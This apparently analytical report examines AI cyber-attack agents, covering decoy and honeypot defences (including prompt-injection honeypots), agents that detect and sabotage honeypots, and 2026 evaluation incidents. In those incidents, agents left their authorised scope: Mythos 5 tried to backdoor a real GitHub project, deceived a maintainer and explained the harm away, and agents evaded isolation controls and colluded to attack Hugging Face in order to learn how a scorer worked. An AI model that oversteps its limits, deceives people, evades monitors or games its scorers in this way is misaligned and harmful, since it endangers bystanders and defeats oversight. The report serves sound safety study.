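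### The race against the response

An attacker doesn't have to stay unseen if it can finish before anyone stops it. Let T be the length of the intrusion, A the time of the first alert that someone acts on, and R the time from that alert until the defenders have shut the attacker out. The attacker wins the race if

T < A + R.

If the alert comes after one hour and the response takes four, the defenders shut the attacker out at hour five. The attacker would have time to finish a three-hour intrusion but not a 15-hour one. All of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would have been shut out before finishing, including the fastest, which took just over five hours.

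In the experiments with AI defenders, the outcome depended heavily on response time (R). On the enterprise range, alias2-mini raised the alarm about an hour and 40 minutes before Opus 4.6 did, but neither contained the attack, so the earlier alarm made no difference to the outcome. On the military range, Opus 4.6 took 32 minutes to detect the attacker and another 16 to contain it.

The two models can be combined. If the attacker spreads its n actions evenly over T hours, only a detection in the first T − R hours comes early enough to stop it. For an intrusion longer than R, the chance of finishing is therefore

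P(finish) = (1 − q)ⁿ⁽ᵀ⁻ᴿ⁾ᐟᵀ,

and a shorter one always finishes. Take 100 actions, a 2% chance of detection for each and a four-hour response. A 15-hour intrusion then succeeds about 23% of the time, a five-hour one about 67%, and a three-hour one always. Cutting the risk per action to 0.5% raises the 15-hour figure to about 69%, which is still worse than being noisy and finishing in three hours. For an attacker with a quick goal, speed can replace stealth. It is little help to one who needs to remain on the network for months.

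This calculation again assumes independence, which here favours the fast attacker. Performing the same 100 actions in a fifth of the time makes bursts of activity more conspicuous, so q would probably rise and the alert would come sooner. Defenders can also trigger the alert earlier, for example with decoys that only an intruder would touch.

Defenders don't always end an intrusion all at once. In CISA's exercise, the defenders gradually reduced the red team's access. An attacker who copies the data before being removed has still succeeded, but may have gained nothing if they had only reached the right server.

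Alias Robotics claims that human operators can't react fast enough to contain AI attackers, but neither of its experiments included a human team. In the example above, a four-hour response would be too late to stop the three-hour intrusion but would stop the 15-hour one about three times in four. To know which case applies to it, a company would have to measure its own response time, including at night and at weekends.

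## Decoys and honeypots against AI attackers

A decoy can alert defenders sooner because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. If someone logs in to a fake server or uses a fake password, the defender has good reason to suspect an intruder without having to find traces among millions of ordinary log entries. Honeypots also keep attackers busy and let defenders watch how they work, according to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models.

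Suppose a network has one server that an attacker wants and nine decoys that look the same from outside. An attacker who tries the ten machines in random order has a 10% chance of reaching the real server before touching a decoy. With d decoys, the chance is 1/(d + 1). If the attacker had a 90% chance of recognising each decoy without touching it, and never mistook the real server for a decoy, the chance of reaching the server first would rise to about 65%. If the attacker already knew which server to go to, the decoys would make no difference.

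An AI agent chooses its next action based on what it has read so far, such as scan results, files and error messages. A decoy can therefore feed it false information, but the agent can also notice that something is odd. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) contrasts fixed attack scripts, which may keep attacking a decoy once they have selected it, with agents, which can reconsider whether the machine is worth more of their budget.

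### Fake assets and manipulative text

Some decoys are ordinary fake assets, such as a planted password. They work if the agent can't tell them from real ones, or tries them anyway. Other decoys contain text written to manipulate a language model, such as a server's reply with a hidden instruction for the agent to identify itself. This technique, called prompt injection, works only if the model follows instructions in text from its target.

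Early work on AI attackers relied heavily on manipulative text. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), two groups introduced such honeypots in late 2024. Reworr and Volkov put one on the public internet to make AI agents reveal themselves. Pasquini and colleagues built Mantis, which tries to make an agent sabotage its own attack and, in its active mode, leads it to compromise the attacker's machine. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented CHeaT, a broader set of defences that also exploit models' biases and limited memory.

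The early results on manipulative text may not hold for current models, because developers increasingly train models and build agent software to resist prompt injection. This training may not protect an agent from a fake password, which contains no injected instruction.

### Separating the decoy from the repair

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested ordinary fake assets with no hidden instructions as decoys on a small mock service that held synthetic records. The service had one deliberate weakness, a debugging page that leaked the real key to the records.

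In the first of four studies, the decoys, including an outdated internal interface and a backup file with a fake key, sat elsewhere on the service. The attacker was a 9.7-billion-parameter model running on a local computer. In both sessions with decoys, it read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. In the one session without decoys, it found the key but kept trying the wrong address until time ran out. Three sessions are too few to establish a rate, but the two successes show that an agent with a working route may never explore far enough to reach a decoy.

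For the second study, Ghifiardi put the bait where the leak had been. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | An error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened with decoy | A fake key that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

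The middle row shows that removing the leak was enough to stop this model. Without that row, the decoy would seem to have prevented all 20 thefts, because replacing a real key with a fake one both removes the leak and adds a trap. The decoy added detection and let the service block the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions.

Ghifiardi notes that few studies of deception include a control with the same hardening but no decoys. A study that compares an exposed system with one that has been hardened and given decoys can show that the combination works, but not how much each contributed.

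Ghifiardi concludes that closing real weaknesses does the preventive work. His experiment could not have found otherwise, though, because hardening alone had already brought the thefts to zero and left the decoy nothing to prevent. Most organisations have weaknesses they don't know about and so can't repair. A decoy might help there by exposing the attacker before it finds one of them. If s is the attacker's success rate without the decoy, and b is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the decoy prevents, then the success rate with the decoy is

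s(1 − b).

Estimating b requires runs with and without the decoy, all with a real weakness left open. Of the two studies, only the first combined an open weakness with a decoy, and the decoy prevented nothing in either session.

Some other studies leave the weakness open. One system, AgentTrap, placed decoys beside the vulnerable part of a web application and lowered the attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to a summary in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026). That makes b about 17%, a modest effect. According to the same summary, another system, AgentSnare, which lures the agent to an emulated machine, had no real compromises on 15 tasks with three attempts each. Evidently b depends a good deal on the decoy and the attacker.

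The 19 detections in Ghifiardi's study probably overstate how often an agent would find the bait by itself, because the prompt told the agent about both the debugging page and the export address. The model was also tiny by current standards. In addition, 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

### Fast responses and false alarms

Ghifiardi's third study tested how fast a decoy can trigger a response. A scripted attacker on Google's cloud logged in to a fake service while holding a valid key to the real one. The real service was refusing the attacker's requests within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login. All 100 requests that a legitimate client made afterwards succeeded. But the response only blocked one known client from one service, which is much easier than removing an intruder from a company's network.

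The fourth study had groups of agents attack the service. In one engagement, the defence cut off three agents 39 to 59 seconds after they received the fake key, while the others kept their access. No agent in that engagement exported any records, but this is weak evidence that the defence worked, because every export request went to an address that didn't exist.

In another engagement, a decoy caught a legitimate AI agent, contrary to the premise that only intruders touch decoys. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, chose the fake key it found there and lost its access.

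Even a small rate of such mistakes could produce more false alarms than real alerts. Suppose attackers trigger a decoy 95% of the time, a company's own agents trigger one in 1% of their sessions, and there are 1,000 legitimate sessions for every attack. The company would get about ten false alarms for each real one. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a company that runs many of its own agents can't assume that every decoy alert means an attack. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, easily reversed responses, like the 15-minute block he used.

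### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues at Soongsil University used decoys differently, letting the attack continue against a copy of the target. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read the application's source code, predicted where attackers would strike, and planned fake pages, addresses and credentials. Once a client touched a decoy or attacked one of the predicted places, a router sent all that client's later requests to an isolated copy, called the "shadow".

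The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these tests. Criminals and spies have used ARTEX in real intrusions. Opus 4.8 attacked 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities from a benchmark called CVE-Bench, and ARTEX attacked the same 40 plus 20 new ones. Each application faced one attack per condition, and the attackers did not know which vulnerability it had. The augmented plan added rules for identifying attackers and a model that created more decoys during the attack.

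| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Static plan | Augmented plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARTEX compromised none of the real targets. Opus 4.8 compromised some, even though the researchers had designed the defence around Opus 4.8's behaviour on these same tasks. This may mean that a stronger attacker is harder to divert, but the two attackers also differed in scaffold and instructions.

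ARTEX's zero success rate on CVE-Bench rests on fewer runs than the table suggests. Under the static plan, only 31 of the 40 tasks had a valid run, mostly because ARTEX had used a forbidden web tool in the others. Across both sets, ARTEX had succeeded without the defence on 30 of the tasks that had a valid run against the static plan. It succeeded on none of those 30 against the static plan, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.6%.

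Under the static plan, ARTEX successfully attacked the shadow, an identical copy of the real target, on 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. A tester who looked only at the real targets would wrongly conclude that the defence had made ARTEX unable to exploit them.

The study doesn't show how much the decoys contributed to this. In the 51 valid ARTEX runs under the static plan, an attack on a predicted weak point gave the attacker away 28 times, and a decoy did so 23 times. More than half of the identifications came from a detection rule that needs no decoys. Without decoys, the same rules might have caught some of the other 23 attackers a little later, or missed them. Roh and colleagues did not test detection alone, or a router that blocks identified attackers. They acknowledge that their results don't show that diverting attackers is better than blocking them.

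The test conditions were also easier for the defence than those on a working website. Only the attacker used the monitored entrance, so the router never had to tell clients apart, and the attacker never changed its identity. On a public site, an attacker could return from a new address and be treated as an unknown visitor. A harmless web crawler never triggered the diversion in 117 runs, but it only followed links, whereas real users also log in, search and upload files.

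### Acting on a trap after naming it

Agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai found in *Honeyquest for LLMs*, as Roh and colleagues report. The study covered 10,962 decisions by 21 models from 10 providers, with 47 human security testers for comparison, according to the company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). The humans fell for the traps about 37% of the time, according to hrbrmstr's *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026).

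The finding comes from questionnaires in which the respondent reads a description of a system with real and fake elements and chooses what to attack, so a wrong choice has no consequences. But Roh and colleagues saw similar behaviour in live attacks. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against the two defences, and five of those reports also called another item a decoy. In one case, it labelled a leaked administrator password a decoy because the login failed, then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, so this weakness may not be common to all models.

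Acting on a suspected trap is not always a mistake. Suppose an agent thinks an item is a decoy with probability p, expects to gain G if it is real and to lose C if it is a trap. Trying the item is worthwhile when

(1 − p)G > pC.

If there is no penalty for touching a decoy, an agent should try even an item it considers 99% likely to be fake. It should try only items it considers less than 50% likely to be fake if the penalty is as large as the reward for success. Most tests have no penalty, so they can't show whether an agent that touched a decoy failed to use what it had noticed or had no reason to avoid it. A test could separate these explanations by ending the run when the agent touches a decoy and telling the agent this beforehand.

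### An attacker that knows the decoys

The agents in most of these experiments had no special knowledge of honeypots. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of one agent, with and without that knowledge, on the same simulated networks. The informed version's prompt explained the known signs of three widely used open-source honeypots and included a rule for classifying them. Each version ran on three open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters.

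The uninformed models correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypot services (19%), and the informed models identified 979 (97%). The raw signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, but the uninformed models mostly did not recognize them as evidence of a honeypot. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection. "Knowledge" seems a better word than "framing", because the informed prompt told the models what the signs meant.

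Most of the test behind the 97% figure also lacked a control. Of the 1,008 services, 864 imitated industrial equipment and its web pages, and the networks contained no genuine equipment of that kind. An agent that labelled every such service a honeypot would have scored perfectly on them. The networks did include both real and fake versions of SSH, a common remote-login service. The informed agent identified 98% of the SSH honeypots and the uninformed one 68%. The informed agent mislabelled the real service as a honeypot once in 142 verdicts, compared with seven times for the uninformed one. The extra knowledge clearly helped, but much less than the headline result suggests.

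The agent also had to probe a service before it could judge whether it was a decoy. On an internal network where any contact with a decoy sets off an alarm, that probe would already have alerted the defender. Recognizing the decoy would save the attacker time and keep it from believing false information, but it would not keep the attack hidden.

Cordeiro and colleagues then let the agents attack the honeypots they had identified. They report a 67% success rate for sabotage, which means disabling a honeypot or corrupting the information it gives. When asked whether to go ahead, the informed version said yes in 655 of 663 decisions (99%), and the uninformed version in 140 of 195 (72%).

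The researchers found the honeypots' flaws themselves, wrote the exploit code and offered it to the agent, which only had to choose a target and approve the attack. The 67% therefore does not measure the models' skill at finding ways to attack honeypots. They also told the agent that the test was authorised, so the 99% approval rate does not measure propensity. The results depend on the honeypot versions tested, and the maintainers of one have since fixed the main reported flaw. The results do show that a decoy is itself software that an attacker can exploit, and that these models will readily exploit it when given the means.

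A suspicious attacker may also avoid real targets. When a question mentioned that honeypots were present, the informed agents switched from attacking a target to avoiding it in 40% of cases, and the uninformed ones in 23%. These targets included real services as well as honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 130 professional human testers, in which those who merely heard that deception might be present made less progress. So decoys might protect real machines even from an attacker that knows about them, by making it doubt what it finds.

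### Amazon's decoy sensors

Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy sensors on the public internet. CJ Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that from 3 October to 5 November 2026 the sensors captured requests from ARTEX agents that included the agents' operating memory.

Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* explains that these sensors imitated popular services for accessing language models. The agents stole keys to such services and used them to pay for the models that ran further thefts. An agent that uses such a service has to send it the context the model needs, which is presumably why the decoys received records of whole campaigns. The decoys worked on real attackers by imitating something the agents needed to operate.

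The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach all of them. The records are the agents' own accounts of their actions, and in the Soongsil experiments ARTEX sometimes reported planted secrets as real. An agent's claim of success therefore needs to be confirmed by the organisation it names.

A later Amazon study gives more detail on a single attack, in which the attacker found a tool for obtaining cloud credentials on a decoy server, tried the credentials within ten seconds and performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could have been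 as fast but could not have used tools it wasn't written for, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the attacker changed its approach.

Moderate confidence seems right, because a person who stepped in during those pauses and left the rest to an agent could have produced much the same timing. Either way, the attacker took bait that it could have examined first.

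Sensors can prove that a kind of attack exists, record its methods and give a minimum count. They can't show what share of attackers would fall for a decoy, because attackers who recognise a sensor and stay away leave no record. Suppose half of all attackers are careful and avoid 95% of sensors, while the other half avoid only 10%. Careful attackers would then make up about 5% of recorded attackers. Recording more attacks wouldn't change that share, even at the scale of MadPot, which registers nearly two billion interactions a day.

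Investigators could estimate the missing share by taking intrusions that victims discovered in other ways and checking how many of those attackers also appear in the sensor records. If 30 out of 100 did, the sensors would be recording roughly 30% of attackers of that kind. The estimate would still leave out attackers whom nobody detected. The sensors also face the open internet, so their records are little help in predicting how an intruder already inside a company would treat a fake password there.

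### Decoys in a capability benchmark

On a range without decoys, an agent does best by trying every password and opening every machine as soon as it finds it. A high score there doesn't show whether the agent would check a password before using it, how much of its budget it would waste on fake machines, or whether it would set off an alarm before reaching its goal.

Testing an AI attacker on the same network with and without decoys would show how the decoys affect it. Ideally, the real weakness would be open in some runs and closed in others. The runs with it closed would show whether decoys still catch an attacker that can't succeed. The network would also need real assets that look as suspicious as the decoys. Otherwise an agent could score well by avoiding anything unusual, and testers wouldn't see how many real openings it missed by doing so.

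A benchmark that reused the same decoys would soon measure how familiar models are with them. Bridges and colleagues describe a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet with only 20 signatures, because the owners had kept the default settings. *Rouxii* shows that a better prompt is enough to get a model to use this sort of knowledge. Published decoys can also end up in the training data of later models.

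Small oversights can also reveal decoys. In the Soongsil study, fake credentials changed on every run, but links to decoy pages kept a label containing the word "artex". The label appeared in the records of 27 of ARTEX's 38 runs under the static plan on CVE-Bench.

Testers therefore need to keep the decoys private and replace them regularly. They could also keep a few old ones for comparison. If an agent avoided 90% of the old decoys but only 40% of equally convincing new ones, most of its apparent caution would come from having seen the old ones.

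## Agents that attacked targets outside their instructions

Benchmark tasks give an agent permission to attack, even when the network holds decoys. To find out how often an agent attacks without permission, researchers need cases in which it left its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions its instructions permit. The best-documented cases are tests that went wrong in 2026. Investigators later repeated parts of these tests under altered conditions, and those experiments are better evidence about intent than the original incidents.

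### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The developers' cyber classifiers were switched off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
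|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 is a restricted model Anthropic offers for cybersecurity work. Most of its 17 actions were part of one effort. An agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent expected a machine inside the range to install the compromised software automatically.

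The agent based its plan on a mistaken link between the exercise and two developers, neither of whom had anything to do with AISI or the test. It had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found the first developer's project, whose name matched a word in the range's fictional theme. From there it reached the second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own network records.

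The agent carried out this misguided plan with some skill, researching the developers, inventing identities and sending the developers messages and files. When a bystander warned in public that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found that no harm resulted, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

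The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the agents as they worked, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The agents never tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

The Hacker News cautions that the figures of 17 and 2 are counts, not rates, because AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Counting runs at least avoids counting one agent's activity repeatedly. Mythos 5 acted outside its scope in 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3%. If the runs were independent and the conditions were the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 2% of the time.

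The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's first unsanctioned action involved an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. GPT-5.6 Sol might not have gone out of scope if it had run alone. Errors in the prompt also affected only some runs. The incident is good evidence that Mythos 5 would repeatedly go out of scope in AISI's set-up, but it gives little reason to think that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to do so as GPT-5.6 Sol.

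### What the prompt allowed

The prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise. They had to compromise three connected networks and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. It gave no rules for using the internet.

Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that the AI's actions were "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but that it "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions". Both can be true because professional penetration testers normally treat the list of systems they may attack as complete, so everything else is off limits even if no one says so. By that convention, the GitHub developers were plainly out of scope.

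The prompt made this convention less clear by also listing some forbidden systems, which could suggest that systems on neither list were allowed. Many real penetration tests also involve deceiving people, and AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents to avoid deception. It had thought this instruction unnecessary because the developers had trained both models to follow written standards of conduct.

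These points make it unclear whether the agents were allowed to use the internet, but they are a much weaker excuse for attacking a stranger. A contractor hired to test three networks could reasonably be unsure about looking something up on GitHub, but should know that the contract didn't cover planting malicious code in someone else's project.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards off-limits methods, which fits the cheating it had already seen on a task made impossible by a faulty set-up. This can't be the full explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the range as intended and still went outside it.

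### Why the agent went ahead

At least five explanations are possible: the agent was pursuing its assigned goal, it misunderstood its scope, it believed everything was simulated, it was playing the part of a hacker, or it disregarded harm to other people. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about what would have stopped the attack.

The first explanation is almost certainly correct but incomplete. Every action served the attempt to solve the range, and the agent had a theory, however mistaken, connecting the developers with the test. It would not have needed one if it had wanted to hurt them for its own sake. But the goal doesn't explain why the agent was prepared to harm bystanders to reach it, since many agents have goals they could advance by harming someone.

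Unclear scope must have contributed to the attack, but other models in the same position mostly did not attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the AISI run from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. If the instructions alone had produced the attack, the other models should have attacked about as often. The comparison somewhat favours the other models, because they took over a run that another model had begun and may have found it easier to change course.

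The agent's written reasoning gives conflicting evidence about whether it believed it was in a simulation. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent first ruled out one method of attack because that would mean "causing real-world harm". It then went back and forth over whether its surroundings were real. Later it wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on attacking. Evidence for either belief was easy to find because the range was a simulation but GitHub was real.

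In an investigation published on 23 October, AISI tested whether Mythos 5 would attack less often if it had clear evidence that its target was real. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of the run so far, of the kind an agent uses to continue after its memory fills up. They then either let it carry on or asked it whether attacking would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. These edits did not reduce the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

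Despite strong evidence that it was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then attacked, or wrongly concluded that the real target was simulated. If it had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that evidence should have made attacks rarer. Its stated belief looks more like a justification for attacking than the reason for it, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning".

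The errors also all favoured the attack. The model never offered an invalid argument that its targets were real. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten would all favour the attack would be 1 in 1,024. But the errors could be one-sided without a motive. A model trained mostly in artificial environments could develop a general habit of mistaking real systems for simulations, even when it had nothing to gain.

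Anthropic tried to separate the habit from the motive in its September assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from that run, one at a time. The copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the run to take the outputs as signs of a real system. A general habit should have affected the copies too, so this is evidence for a bias that arose during the task.

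That argument has a gap because the copies saw the outputs without the earlier context. The prompt in the original run falsely stated that there was no internet access, which gave the model a reason to expect a simulation. A cleaner comparison would give fresh copies the same false statement but no task to finish. If they still took the outputs to be real, the pressure of the task would be the more likely cause of the original model's behavior.

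In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to a model's admissions of guilt. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer, so at least some of its answers depended on who it was told would see them.

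The other models in Anthropic's assessment behaved differently, and one explanation doesn't fit them all:

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, and therefore in scope because it shared a name with the fictional target | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it attack much less often |
| Internal research model | Part of a full replica of the internet | It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays it continued |
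| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation, despite strong evidence | Only unambiguous evidence of the real internet made it stop |

Misunderstood scope explains most of what Opus 4.7 did, although the model was reckless not to check. It explains much less of what Mythos 5 did. The last row also qualifies AISI's finding. Mythos 5 stopped in the PyPI incident once the evidence was strong enough, but a plain statement in its own notes did not stop it in the GitHub experiments. Perhaps the model treats such a note as one more clue to explain away. The two incidents also differ in other ways, and AISI's experiment started after the agent had already done a great deal, so it does not measure how readily a fresh agent would choose the same attack.

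Nobody has properly tested whether role-play explains the agents' behavior. The prompt told the agents they were security experts in a contest, and a model that kept playing a hacker might deceive people because hackers do. It might also admit the harm when asked directly, then resume the role. AISI could test this by giving some agents the same task without the role and comparing attack rates. The initial refusal to cause real harm is weak evidence against role-play, since a fictional hacker would have less reason to rule it out.

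The experiments favour the view that Mythos 5 was pursuing its task with too little regard for harm, and that biased reasoning helped it continue. Loose instructions gave it more freedom to act. Complete indifference to harm fits less well, because an indifferent model would not need to argue that its victim was simulated, and would not have stopped in the PyPI replays when the evidence became unambiguous. AISI adds that written reasoning cannot by itself establish what drove a model's actions, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about its training.

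Biased reasoning also misleads monitors that read it. Anthropic found that monitors which check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as unreal. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A company that wants to know whether its agent is attacking someone should therefore check where the agent's traffic goes before considering the agent's explanations.

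### A simulated repeat with GPT-6 Astra

AISI then tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour. It set difficult cyber challenges on which earlier attempts had failed and made internet access appear to be available by accident. Other models generated the result of every tool call, so the tested models could not reach any real network or project. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the results that OpenAI included in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model.

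GPT-6 Astra pursued attacks on simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the prompt did not address internet use, but in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when it prohibited internet access. The prohibition reduced the rate of attacks by about 97%, so most of them depended on unclear scope. Unclear scope does not explain the two runs in which the model pursued attacks despite the prohibition.

In a comparison AISI published on 28 September, Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

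Astra's two figures, 12% and 29.2%, differ by more than chance would explain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 12% (60 in 499) is about 9% to 15%. They must come from different situations, different versions of the model or different ways of counting. Neither figure is a fixed property of Astra, so they don't contradict each other.

A small calculation shows how far the choice of situations can move such a rate. Suppose a model attacks in 5% of runs that start from the beginning and in 80% of runs that start after several honest attempts have failed. A test in which a tenth of the runs are of the second kind gives an overall rate of 12.5%. If a third of them are, the rate is 30%. The model is the same in both tests. These numbers are invented, but measured rates for a single model vary at least as widely:

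| Model | Situation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | AISI's original runs, any unsanctioned action | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic's replays from one point in the GitHub run | 83% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic's simulated task with no solution in scope, severely harmful action | About 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI's simulation, internet use not addressed | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI's simulation, internet access prohibited | 0.4% |
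| GPT-6 Astra | AISI's comparison of 28 September | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, flags for serious misbehaviour | 0.06% |

The last row comes from 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, according to Gooding, and covers other kinds of misbehaviour, such as bypassing a safeguard on a live system. It is the closest of the seven rows to ordinary work. The high rates come from situations that researchers chose because misbehaviour seemed likely. This is the right way to find and study a rare failure, but predicting how often it would occur in use also requires knowing how often users put agents in such situations.

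The same problem affects rankings of models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In one test cited in OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both rankings may be accurate for their own situations. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model may not think of attempting one or may give up halfway, in which case its low attack rate reflects lack of skill as well as restraint. AISI could estimate how much is due to lack of skill by counting the runs in which each model began planning such an attack and the share of those in which it carried the attack out. If GPT-5.6 Sol planned attacks as often as Astra but completed them less often,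 its apparent restraint would disappear in a more capable successor.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caution applies to the 0% figure.

None of these rates measures malice, because in all these tests harm was a way to complete a difficult task rather than the model's goal. Researchers looking for malice would have to make harm useless, for example by giving an agent an easy solution within its scope and seeing whether it attacked a bystander anyway. An agent that attacks only after legitimate methods fail is still dangerous, but its owner can reduce the danger by setting tasks it can do and letting it give up.

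The little evidence available counts against malice. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. In a set of AISI runs chosen because they were likely to produce violations, Astra considered its scope every time and tried to ask for permission 81% of the time. A model that intended harm would have little reason to ask. But in 27% of cases Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising that they were automated. It therefore seems to have known that it might not have permission.

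### The attack on Hugging Face

All but one of AISI's affected runs involved the same model, and most of the activity came from a single agent. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, involved hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills internally when the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Kumari reports that the agents reached limited internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face.

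OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that a group of its own agents had probably carried it out. AISI noticed its own agents' behaviour sooner, after about three days.

METR reviewed the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

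That is 58% of the agents. Because the agents influenced one another, this isn't an estimate of the model's propensity to join such an attack. As with repeated runs on one network, 1,200 of them may provide little more information than a few independent agents. The figure is better evidence of how a plan spreads through a group than of what one agent would do alone.

METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Either aim would explain the attack without any intent to damage Hugging Face. Stolen answers would help an agent pass one test, but an agent that learned how the scorer worked could use that knowledge on every later test with the same scorer. Its scores would then be less trustworthy even if it stole no answers.

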